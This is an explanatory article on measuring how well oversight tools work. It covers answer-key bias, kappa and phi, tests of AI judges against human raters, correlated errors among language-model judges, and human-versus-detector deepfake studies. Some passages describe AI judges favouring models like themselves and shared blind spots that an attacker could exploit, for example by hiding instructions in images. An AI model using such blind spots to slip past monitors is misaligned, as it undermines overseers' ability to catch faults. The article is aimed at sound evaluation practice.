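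An answer key can also be biased towards the tool it is used to evaluate. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) studied people who label the grammar of sentences, often by correcting a program's output instead of starting from scratch, and found that their labels leaned towards the program's suggestions. If moderators produce a key by reviewing a tool's flags, the tool's score against that key will probably be too high.

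### What agreement between people can show

When evaluators have no independent key, they usually measure how often people agree with each other. Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two people who both say "fine" to nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two moderators each flag 10% of items and agree on 91%. If they flagged at random, they would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$, so kappa is $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. Each moderator flags only 55% of the items the other flags. If each of them flagged half the items, the same 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.82.

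Kappa therefore depends on both how common each label is and how careful people are. In simulations with a fixed 10% error rate, *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) found that when a label became very rare or very common, one agreement coefficient fell, another rose and a third stayed the same. It warns against universal cut-offs for "good" or "poor" agreement. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining where people disagree.

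A tool can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If two people each judge yes-or-no items correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree 68% of the time, when both are right or both are wrong ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). A perfect tool agrees with each of them 80% of the time, because only the person can be wrong in that comparison. Researchers nevertheless often call agreement between people a ceiling on what a machine can achieve, or at least on what anyone can measure. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), for example, uses the word "ceiling" for the agreement between two people who checked an AI judge's assessments of meeting summaries.

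In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulated labellers to show that a model can agree with labellers more than they agree with each other. The labellers followed the same rule but made many random errors. Kappa between them averaged 0.16, while a model trained on their labels reached about 0.35 with each of them. The model could still reach higher agreement than the labellers when they had different thresholds, but its agreement was lower than theirs when it lacked information that mattered a lot to their decisions.

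Errors in the key limit how high a perfect tool can score. If $a = 1$ in the formula for measured accuracy, the score is $1 - e$, so a perfect tool scores 90% against a key that is 90% right. Only a tool that shares some of the key's mistakes can score higher. A majority vote of several labellers raises this limit if their mistakes are mostly independent.

Comparisons with a majority label need care for the same reason. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored 168 images. Kappa between pairs of people averaged 0.531, and the judge's kappa with the majority label was 0.729, higher than for any pair of people. This comparison favors the judge because a majority label contains less noise than one person's label. It is fairer to compare the judge with each person individually. Those kappas ranged from 0.532 to 0.581, which supports the paper's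 more modest conclusion that a fifth person would not have been more reliable than the judge.

An AI judge's agreement with people is weak evidence of its accuracy when people barely agree with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether models had given in to pressure from a user. On 30 items, agreement (kappa) was 0.395 between two people and ranged from 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge. The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to borderline cases, which is plausible because most of it involved partial capitulation. But the numbers could look the same if the people and the judge were all unreliable.

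### Testing AI judges against people

Many oversight tools are AI judges, meaning language models that label or rate material. Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, both measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for instance, a judge of whether replies broke a rubric had a kappa of 0.71 with people, who had a kappa of 0.76 with each other. These values look close, but the comparison doesn't establish how small the gap must be before the judge can replace a person.

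Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a yes-or-no decision. Their test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one person aside and check, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate how often each does at least as well as the other. The model wins against that person if its rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The allowance is 10 points for crowd workers and 20 for experts.
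3. Repeat this for every person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results varied even within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed when asked about colour, but the models struggled with shape.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible result. This is appropriate if the majority defines the right answer. But on a question of fact, a model that reproduces all of the majority's mistakes scores higher than one that corrects them.

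A newer version drops the requirement that the same people label every item, which crowdsourced data rarely meet. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how agreement changes. It is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance, here a 10% rise in disagreement. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt.

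One of the image datasets also had official labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test against accuracy. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is encouraging, but people were right 94% of the time on those images, so the majority was probably rarely wrong. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that biases shared by people and the model limit every test that relies on human labels. They also found that a model answering at random can pass when people hardly agree, and advise against relying on the test in such cases.

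Items with more than one defensible rating cause a different problem. Suppose a comment is toxic on one reading of the instructions and acceptable on another. A person and an AI judge may both accept either rating, but if each has to pick one, they may pick differently and appear to disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. On a toxicity task, the judge that best matched people's decisions ranked second from bottom under forced choice. The judge that ranked first under forced choice was 30% worse at matching those decisions.

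The size of that effect is uncertain because the datasets recorded only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate which other answers people would have accepted. Their basic point doesn't depend on the simulation, since different sets of opinions can produce the same forced choices. They recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or asking for all reasonable answers. Whoever deploys the judge can then decide whether to block borderline items.

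It also helps to report results by how much people agreed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five labellers gave the same answer on only about 25% of items. On these items, an AI judge making a yes-or-no decision was right 93% of the time, and it performed worse on items where people agreed less.

### Better answer keys

For questions of fact, evaluators can often find an answer key that depends less on opinion. One option is to wait for later outcomes, such as a cancer diagnosed after the reader cleared the scan. This takes time, and some harms never come to light. The tool can also prevent the evidence from appearing. If it blocks a payment as fraudulent, nobody may ever learn whether the payment was honest.

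Planting faults avoids the wait, because an evaluator who inserts a dangerous command or a fake video already knows the answer for that item. However, the answer key covers only faults that somebody thought to plant, and these may be easier to spot than natural ones. The other items may also contain real faults, and if a tool finds one, the evaluator will wrongly count it as a false alarm.

Experts can also settle disputed items by looking at evidence. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) took a similar approach to cybersecurity questions, but an AI model searched authoritative sources and people checked some of its verdicts. It examined questions on which at least half the models had chosen the same "wrong" answer. The key was wrong in 23.8% of these cases and right in 65.4%, so agreement among even that many models is weak evidence against a key.

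Adjudicators vary in strictness. When *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) had three AI models review suspicious labels in a test set of human preferences, one model confirmed 191 errors, but at least two agreed on only 118 and all three on 38. The AI adjudicators in *Hard or Mislabeled?* missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. Human experts are expensive and scarce. Ansari and colleagues could review only 56 of the 70 problems in one physics benchmark.

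A formal check is a program that tests whether an answer meets a stated condition. Formal checks cost little to run and are consistent, but they test only what the programmer wrote. Xiao and Cai found a scheduling task that allowed at most one hour between requests, while its checker allowed 24. A tax benchmark's scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting the scorer raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. A correct total can also come from faulty reasoning. One reference program counted a dependant twice, omitted the taxpayer and still produced the right exemption.

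An evaluator can test any answer key by giving adjudicators a random sample of items without showing them the key's label or the tool's. The sample should include items on which the key and the tool agree. If the key is 90% accurate and the tool copies it, the tool will be wrong on about ten of every 100 such items, compared with fewer than one for a 95% accurate tool whose mistakes are independent of the key's.

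## How is the overlap between human and machine errors measured?

An evaluator with a reliable answer key can mark a person and a tool right or wrong on every item, then compare the two records to see whether they fail on the same items. This overlap determines how much either could add to the other, and it can't be worked out from their accuracy scores alone.

### Four outcomes and an ideal chooser

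Each item has one of four outcomes:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | Both right | Only the person right (opportunity) |
| **Person wrong** | Only the tool right (risk) | Both wrong |

The terms "opportunity" and "risk" come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). They make most sense for an organisation that uses the tool's answer by default and sometimes lets a person overrule it. The opportunity, $\Omega$, is the share of items on which overruling the tool would correct a mistake. The risk, $R$, is the share on which it would introduce one.

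An ideal chooser would pick the right answer whenever either the human or the machine gives it, so it would fail only when both are wrong. Nobody can build one, because it would need the correct answers in advance, but its accuracy is the upper limit for any method of choosing between the two answers.

The ideal chooser beats the tool by exactly $\Omega$ and beats the person by exactly $R$. Its gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller share:

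$$\text{gain} = \min(\Omega, R)$$

Suppose the person alone is right on 15% of items and the tool alone is right on 3%. The person is then 12 points more accurate, and even always picking the correct answer when the two disagree would add only 3 points to the person's score. Reporting only that the person corrects the tool on 15% of items would make the combination sound much more valuable than it is.

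### Phi and error consistency

Two checkers that each miss 20% of items could miss exactly the same ones or have no misses in common, so equal accuracy doesn't show how much their errors overlap. Raw agreement is also a weak measure of overlap, because accurate checkers often agree by chance.

The phi coefficient corrects for chance. Let $m_P$ and $m_T$ be the shares of items that the person and the tool get wrong, and $m_{PT}$ the share that both get wrong:

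$$\phi = \frac{m_{PT} - m_P m_T}{\sqrt{m_P(1-m_P)\,m_T(1-m_T)}}$$

Phi is 0 if the mistakes are independent, positive if they coincide more often than by chance, and 1 if they fall on exactly the same items. It can reach 1 only when the human and the machine have the same error rate.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a similar measure, called error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy*. It applies Cohen's kappa to whether each answer was right or wrong, instead of to the answers themselves. Observed agreement is the share of items that the human and the machine both get right or both get wrong, and chance agreement is the share expected if their mistakes were independent.

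Phi and error consistency are identical when the person and the tool have equal error rates, and differ somewhat otherwise. If a person gets 20% of items wrong, and a tool gets those items and another 20% of all items wrong, phi is 0.61 and error consistency is 0.55.

Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa or phi. Geirhos and colleagues rejected correlation as a measure of agreement, while Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prefers phi, a correlation coefficient, because kappa mixes the dependence between errors with how common they are. For someone deciding whether to add a second checker, the number of items both checkers get wrong is probably more useful than either coefficient.

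Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare people with image-recognition networks. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and a standard network, ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, had similarly low error consistency with people (0.066) but high error consistency with ResNet-50 (0.711).

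Those networks are old, and the pictures were deliberately odd. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which networks trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. It also notes that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. The paper's own measure, CAPA, counts them as disagreement and also uses the probability a model gives each option. Counting different wrong answers as disagreement makes no difference for a tool that only flags or doesn't flag, since it can be wrong about an item in only one way.

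Small test sets make all these measures unreliable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concluded that the gap between human and machine errors is probably real but that error consistency is too noisy to distinguish one model from another. It recommends confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which means recalculating the measure on many random resamples of the items. Suppose a test has 50 bad items, and a person and a tool each miss 20% of them. On average, they will miss two of the same items if their mistakes are independent, and six if phi is 0.5. Four shared misses would be nearly as likely in the first case as in the second.

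Mistakes in the answer key can inflate the measured overlap, because two checkers that are both right about a mislabelled item are both marked wrong. If two independent checkers are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no items and the key is wrong on a random 5% of them, phi is about 0.10 instead of 0.

Evaluators should also measure overlap separately for bad and good items. When 50 of 10,000 items are bad, a single figure for the whole set mostly reflects shared false alarms and very little of the shared misses.

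### A worse tool can be a better second checker

Take 1,000 bad items, of which a person misses 200. Tool A also misses 200, so it matches the person. Tool B misses 400. Assume that adding either tool to the person would produce the same number of false alarms. (How many that is depends on the rule for combining their answers.)

If Tool A's misses are independent of the person's, both miss $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of the items, or 40. If phi is instead 0.5, the formula gives $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 12\%$, or 120. If Tool B's misses are independent of the person's, both miss $0.2 \times 0.4 = 8\%$, or 80.

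| Second checker | Misses alone | Phi with the person | Both miss | At least one catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, independent errors | 200 | 0 | 40 | 960 |
| Tool A, correlated errors | 200 | 0.5 | 120 | 880 |
| Tool B, independent errors | 400 | 0 | 80 | 920 |

Tool B misses twice as many items as the person but still catches 120 of the 200 that the person misses. The correlated version of Tool A catches only 80 of them. Tool A is a better second checker than Tool B only if the phi between its errors and the person's is below 0.25, but an evaluator who knew only the tools' miss rates would choose Tool A regardless of phi.

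Matching human performance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to be useful. Tool B performs much worse than the person but still helps a lot. A tool that missed exactly the same items as the person would match human performance and add nothing. This holds only if the person keeps checking. If the tool replaces the person, overlap no longer matters, and Tool B would double the number of misses.

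Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested when it helps to combine people and software. 145 people and five image-recognition networks classified pictures with varying amounts of visual noise. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence of two people, two networks, or one of each. A mixed pair often outperformed both a pair of people and a pair of networks, sometimes even when one member was clearly weaker. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the benchmark for AI "need not necessarily be human-level performance".

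However, mixed pairs won only when the person and the network had fairly similar accuracy. The mixed pair had to beat a pair of people as well as one person, which is a stricter test than the one in the example. This test makes sense for an organisation that could spend the money on a second reviewer. The range of accuracies over which mixed pairs won depended on correlation, which was estimated at about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These are correlations in underlying confidence in each label, so they can't be compared directly with phi. In the researchers' theoretical calculations, reducing the correlation between person and network to zero widened the range but didn't remove its limits.

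Their mathematics also shows when a weaker partner stops being useful. Let $a_H$ and $a_M$ measure how strongly the person's and the machine's confidence favours the correct label, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. In the model, greater correlation lowers the pair's accuracy as long as

$$\rho < \min\left(\frac{a_M}{a_H}, \frac{a_H}{a_M}\right)$$

When $\rho$ equals that ratio, the weaker source adds nothing. A tool whose signal is 60% as strong as the person's would help at a correlation of 0.4 but add nothing at 0.6. Above that point, greater correlation improves the pair, because the model can use the weaker source to estimate and subtract the noise they share. This is unlikely to help much in practice, since it requires a precise estimate of the correlation and a statistical rule that a human reviewer couldn't apply by eye.

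### Why people and machines make the same mistakes

The simplest reason is that some items are hard for everyone. In the earlier voting example, each person was right on 90% of the easier items and 40% of the rest. Phi between any two people is about 0.29 across all the items, even though their mistakes are independent within each group of items.

Engineers learned from a software experiment not to assume that failures are independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority of the versions. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor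 at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

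Copying probably doesn't explain the shared failures, because many of them involved students at different universities. The students also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which had been tested by earlier researchers and then revised.

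Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper covered one small program and warned that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but did not claim that they don't work.

A recent replication with AI programmers supports both halves of that conclusion. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs, all written by AI agents from the same specification, on a million cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, when 115 would be expected if failures were independent. The paper traces many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but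 with independent failures the average would have been less than one.

Another reason is that AI models often learn from similar data, and some are modified versions of the same earlier model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither.

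This measure shows whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, whereas phi shows whether they tend to be wrong on the same items. Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using CAPA, which is sensitive to both kinds of overlap. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison excluded pairs from the same developer. The similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

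Correlated errors matter when one model checks another, because an AI judge that makes the same mistake as the model will mark its wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this advantage is deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was weaker, between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, a Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice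 version of the questions (51% against 41%). The study can't establish that similarity causes the favouritism, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

Adding more AI judges helps less than it might seem. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel of $k$ judges is worth from the average phi between them, $\bar\phi$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

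In Kohli's study, the errors of nine models from seven companies had an average correlation (phi) of 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so together the models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so items that are hard only for AI models would not have counted as hard. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

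People are promising second checkers partly because they don't share this history. The correlations in Steyvers and colleagues' study fit that idea, as do Shi and colleagues' later measurements on safety-related tasks.

Training on human labels can reduce this advantage. If moderators consistently mistake sarcasm for abuse, a tool trained on their decisions will probably learn to do the same. The moderators' random mistakes matter less because they follow no pattern that a tool could learn. An experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests that a tool doesn't have to learn every mistake in its labels. They trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, then looked at test questions that the weak model got wrong but the strong model got right when trained on correct labels. When trained on the weak model's labels instead, the strong model still answered about 72% of these questions correctly.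 It also gained more from this training when the two models' errors were less alike.

People can also adopt a tool's errors if they see its answers before they decide. Suppose Tool A misses 200 items and the person, judging separately, misses only 40 of those. If the person then sees the tool's verdicts and accepts every "nothing wrong here", the pair will miss all 200. Steyvers and colleagues argue that AI advice should be accurate and as independent as possible from human judgment. Evaluators need to measure overlap with separate judgments, to learn what the combination could achieve, and again in the working arrangement, to learn how much of that independence remains.

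### When someone looks for the shared blind spot

Phi and the count of shared misses are averages over the items in a test set. They are reasonable guides when future items will resemble those in the test, as with tumours on scans. They are less reliable when someone, such as a fraudster, can choose what to submit.

Suppose the person and a third tool, Tool C, both miss only 30 of the 1,000 bad items, but those 30 are all of the test's malicious instructions hidden inside images. On average, Tool C is a better second checker than even the independent version of Tool A, which leaves 40 shared misses. But an attacker who discovers the pattern can hide every attack in an image and get them all past both checkers. If Tool A's 40 shared misses have no common feature, the attacker has much less to exploit. Goel and colleagues raise a similar worry, that people may come to rely more on AI systems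 to check each other just as those systems' blind spots converge.

Scattered misses aren't entirely safe either. With a shared miss rate of 4%, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about an 87% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts succeed or fail independently. Most of those attempts would raise an alarm, so the risk is lower if the organisation can identify and block the attacker after the first alarm. But anyone who can buy the same tool can test attacks on it in private, then show the ones it misses to a few friends to see whether they notice them.

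An evaluator can ask skilled testers to search for items that fool both the person and the tool, and record how many attempts they need. The testers should target the pair together, since an item that fools the tool may be obvious to a person. Even if two pairs each have 40 shared misses on the same test set, a determined tester could take much longer with one pair than the other to find a method that fools both the person and the tool every time.

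## What do deepfake detection studies show?

Researchers have been testing people and software on the same deepfakes since about 2020, and which did better has varied from study to study. Much of the variation comes from differences in how developers trained the detectors, which people took part and how good the fakes were.

### Three contests over one collection

Facebook released a large collection of real and manipulated videos for its Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition that ended in 2020. Three teams used videos from this collection to compare people with detectors, and each got a different result.

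In *Deepfake detection*, Korshunov and Marcel (2020) asked viewers whether the face in each clip was real and ran two neural networks on the same clips. Viewers spotted 71% of the easy fakes but 25% of the very difficult ones. The networks, which had been trained on other datasets, did poorly on fakes that people found very easy to spot.

Groh and colleagues ran a much larger contest in 2022, with about 15,000 participants. Most individuals beat the leading model at picking the fake out of a pair of videos. On single videos, the model beat most individuals and did about as well as a crowd's pooled answer. People who saw the model's prediction became more accurate on average, but often became less accurate when the prediction was wrong. The model had won Facebook's competition, so it had been trained on the same collection.

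Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, showed 70 ten-second clips from the collection, half of them fake, to 1,901 American undergraduates. The students were right 63% of the time. Of two detectors from 2018–2019, FaceForensics was right 49% of the time and the other 39%. The researchers left out detectors whose training had included this collection, because those might have recognised the test material. That is a fair test of existing software on unfamiliar fakes, but they acknowledge that it may understate what a detector trained for the task could do.

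People did about equally well in the last two studies (66% on single videos in Groh's and 63% in the later one), although the clips and the participants differed. The detectors did worse in the later study. Both studies took their videos from the same collection, so differences in the detectors' training are more likely to explain the drop than improvements in fakes between 2022 and 2026.

### Still faces and opposite biases

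Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that automated detectors outperformed people on still faces. They asked 2,203 students to rate 200 faces each, half real photographs and half made by the image generator StyleGAN2. The students were right 49% of the time. The better detector was right 97% of the time, and a second detector, which looked for unusual frequency patterns, was right 79% of the time.

The test suited the software because the researchers chose two detectors that earlier work had shown could pick up the traces this type of generator leaves. The better detector was trained on images from ProGAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN2. The researchers also discarded fakes with visible faults such as warping, which removed some of the clues people rely on.

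They describe the students as having a "truth bias" and the video detector as having a "lie bias". Their results are easier to interpret as true and false positive rates:

| | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Students, faces | 31% | 33% |
| Detector, faces | 97% | 3% |
| Students, videos | 50% | 25% |
| Detector, videos | 83% | 86% |

The students flagged about a third of the faces, whether real or fake, which is no better than flagging a third of them at random. Outperforming the students is therefore very little evidence that the detector works. Its own error rates are much better evidence, at least for StyleGAN2 faces. On videos, the detector flagged about five in six clips, whether or not they were fake. Raising its threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would probably have reduced correct detections about as quickly.

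Pehlivanoglu and colleagues conclude that people and AI should work together because they have different strengths. But the opposite biases of the students and the detector don't guarantee that combining their verdicts improves accuracy. Suppose their verdicts are independent within the real clips and within the fakes. If a clip counts as fake only when both flag it, the pair catches $0.50 \times 0.83 = 41.5\%$ of fakes and wrongly flags $0.25 \times 0.86 = 21.5\%$ of real clips, for an accuracy of 60% on a balanced set. If one flag is enough, the pair catches 91.5% of fakes but also flags 89.5% of real clips, for an accuracy of 51%. Both rules do worse than the students alone because the detector flags real clips about as often as fakes.

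### Phone videos and the average detector

A study that tests only one or two detectors may happen to pick weak ones. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 95 detectors. They trained each of 32 published designs separately on three datasets, leaving out one combination that was technically impossible.

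The researchers used two sets of 1,000 videos, each half fake. One was a sample from DF40, a benchmark of YouTube footage in which people mostly face the camera. For the other, CharadesDF, 100 people filmed themselves at home doing everyday things such as drinking from a mug, and the researchers swapped the faces using free software. A separate group of 100 participants judged each set, and each person rated 60 videos on a five-point scale.

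The average participant was right on 74.3% of the DF40 videos, and the average detector was right on 61.0%. On the home videos, most of which were shot on phones, participants averaged 78.4% and detectors averaged 53.7%.

But anyone deploying a detector would choose one of the better ones. Some of the 95 called nearly everything fake, and many had been trained only on older fakes. The best detectors were right about 93% of the time on DF40, well above the average participant, though they had been trained on similar fakes from the same dataset. On the phone videos, no detector got more than 63.1% right. People therefore seem to do better than even the best detectors on the phone videos, but not on DF40.

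Part of the failure on phone videos came from the choice of threshold. One version of a detector called Effort had an AUC of 0.753 on these videos but classified only 57.7% of them correctly at the fixed threshold of 0.5. A threshold chosen for phone videos would have improved its accuracy but probably not closed the gap with human participants, since they had an average individual AUC of 0.846.

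### What combining them added

Postiglione and colleagues also combined the judgments. They turned each rating into a number $p$ between 0 (definitely real) and 1 (definitely fake), then took a weighted average within each group. A judge's weight $w$ was that judge's accuracy on all the other videos. For the hybrid, they gave the two groups equal influence:

$$p_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad p_{\text{hybrid}} = \frac{p_{\text{people}} + p_{\text{detectors}}}{2}$$

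About six people rated each video, so without the equal split the 95 detectors would have swamped them.

| | DF40 | Phone videos |
|---|---|---|
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Hybrid | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Adding the detectors raised the score by five points on DF40 but did not raise it on phone videos. The DF40 gain looks less impressive given that the best single detector scored 93.4% there. That comparison is slightly unfair to the hybrid, because nobody could be sure beforehand which detector would score highest.

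Setting the weights requires videos with known labels, which an organisation facing a new kind of fake may not have. The weights matter little, though, since the hybrid scored 92.5% on DF40 and 91.4% on phone videos with plain averages. The choice between averaging and voting matters much more. When each group cast a single majority vote, the hybrid's accuracy on phone videos fell to 59.7%, while the people's majority vote alone scored 89.7%. This is probably because two votes tie whenever the groups disagree, and the published figures fit a rule that counts ties as fake. The detectors' majority vote labelled roughly three-quarters of the genuine phone videos fake, so the hybrid repeated nearly all of those false alarms.

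The paper also reports that the hybrid made no "catastrophic" errors, meaning ratings more than 0.7 away from the truth. People's catastrophic errors were mostly missed fakes, and the detectors' were all false alarms. The two groups never made a catastrophic error on the same video. The paper takes this as confirmation that their errors are independent, but there were too few errors to tell. On the phone videos, the people made eight and the detectors seven, among 779 videos in which software could find a face. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be $8 \times 7 / 779 \approx 0.07$ videos, so finding none would be unsurprising even if the errors were modestly correlated.

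Averaging also makes extreme ratings rare. The combined detectors were wrong on 39% of phone videos but catastrophically wrong on fewer than 1%. The hybrid made about as many mistakes on these videos as the people did, but with less confidence. The lower confidence could still be useful to an organisation that sends uncertain cases for a further check.

### A crowd and an investigator

Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, reported an even larger human advantage. People had an average AUC of 0.931 across seven categories of fake, and the best of ten detectors had 0.725. The 271 participants each watched 20 silent five-second clips. The researchers averaged everyone's ratings of a clip, about 17 of them, before calculating the AUC, so the human score reflects the judgment of a group rather than a typical person, while each detector was scored individually.

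The crowd was also too cautious about calling clips fake. On fakes from four of the most advanced generators, its AUC was 0.914, yet it flagged only 47.5% of the fakes and none of the real clips. A lower threshold would have caught many more. People therefore look excellent at spotting these fakes if judged by AUC, even though they missed more than half of them.

In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026), ten online workers judged each of 96 clips, some of which had altered sound, pictures or both. The workers rarely called authentic clips fake but missed many manipulations, and combining their answers could not recover the ones that most of them had missed. They also had trouble telling whether the sound, the picture or both had been altered.

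Soprano's team did not test detectors. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Markert and Böttinger, 2021) did, though only for fake voices, through an online game in which people competed against software. Both struggled with certain kinds of fake, which weakens the hope that each will catch what the other misses.

Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, tested free tools that an investigator might use. On 150 images, 90 of them fake, an investigator with law enforcement experience was right 94% of the time. Three AI classifiers scored between 66% and 79%. Each classifier missed all ten fakes made with HeyGen, a commercial avatar generator.

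The 94% appears to be one person's score, so it shows that an experienced investigator can do very well on these images, but not how well investigators do in general. The paper also reports scores of 69% to 78% for three forensic tools, which display features such as compression patterns for a person to interpret. Those scores come from a different set of 100 images and already include an investigator's judgment, so they can't be ranked against the 94%.

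The disagreements are more informative than the ranking. The investigator and FaceOnLive, the best classifier, disagreed on 23% of images, and the investigator was right in 83% of those cases. So the investigator alone was right on about 19% of all images, and the tool alone on about 4%. Even someone who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would be only about 4 percentage points more accurate than the investigator. An organisation that relies on the tool by default could gain up to about 19 points by adding the investigator.

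### When the generators change

Most of these studies used face swaps or animated portraits. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested people and detectors on entire scenes produced by seven recent video generators. The benchmark has 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 generated ones, all silent and five seconds long. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, flagged 52.6% of the fakes they saw and 24% of the real videos.

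The paper's description of the first figure as "near chance" is misleading. Someone who flagged 24% of videos at random would catch 24% of the fakes. People caught more than that, so they had some real skill. Because they gave yes-or-no answers, their results give a single point on the ROC graph instead of a curve. Joining that point to the corners of the graph with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.64, and a smooth curve of the usual shape would give about 0.71. The nine detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.440 to 0.697, so people did about as well as the best detector, though neither did well.

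In the same sessions, the same volunteers also judged fakes from two other recent benchmarks, flagging 74.5% of those from CelebDF++ and 69.8% of those from DeepSpeak v2. Their false positive rate hardly changed. This is unusually well-controlled evidence that a human baseline goes out of date, because the people, instructions and clip length were the same while the fakes differed. The detectors' scores also went out of date, with AUCs between 0.756 and 0.943 on CelebDF++, which consists of face swaps and animated faces.

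The averages also hide large differences between generators. The table shows the detector with the best overall score, GenD-PE, and another, PwTF-DVD. Some generators started from a written description and others from the first frame of a real video.

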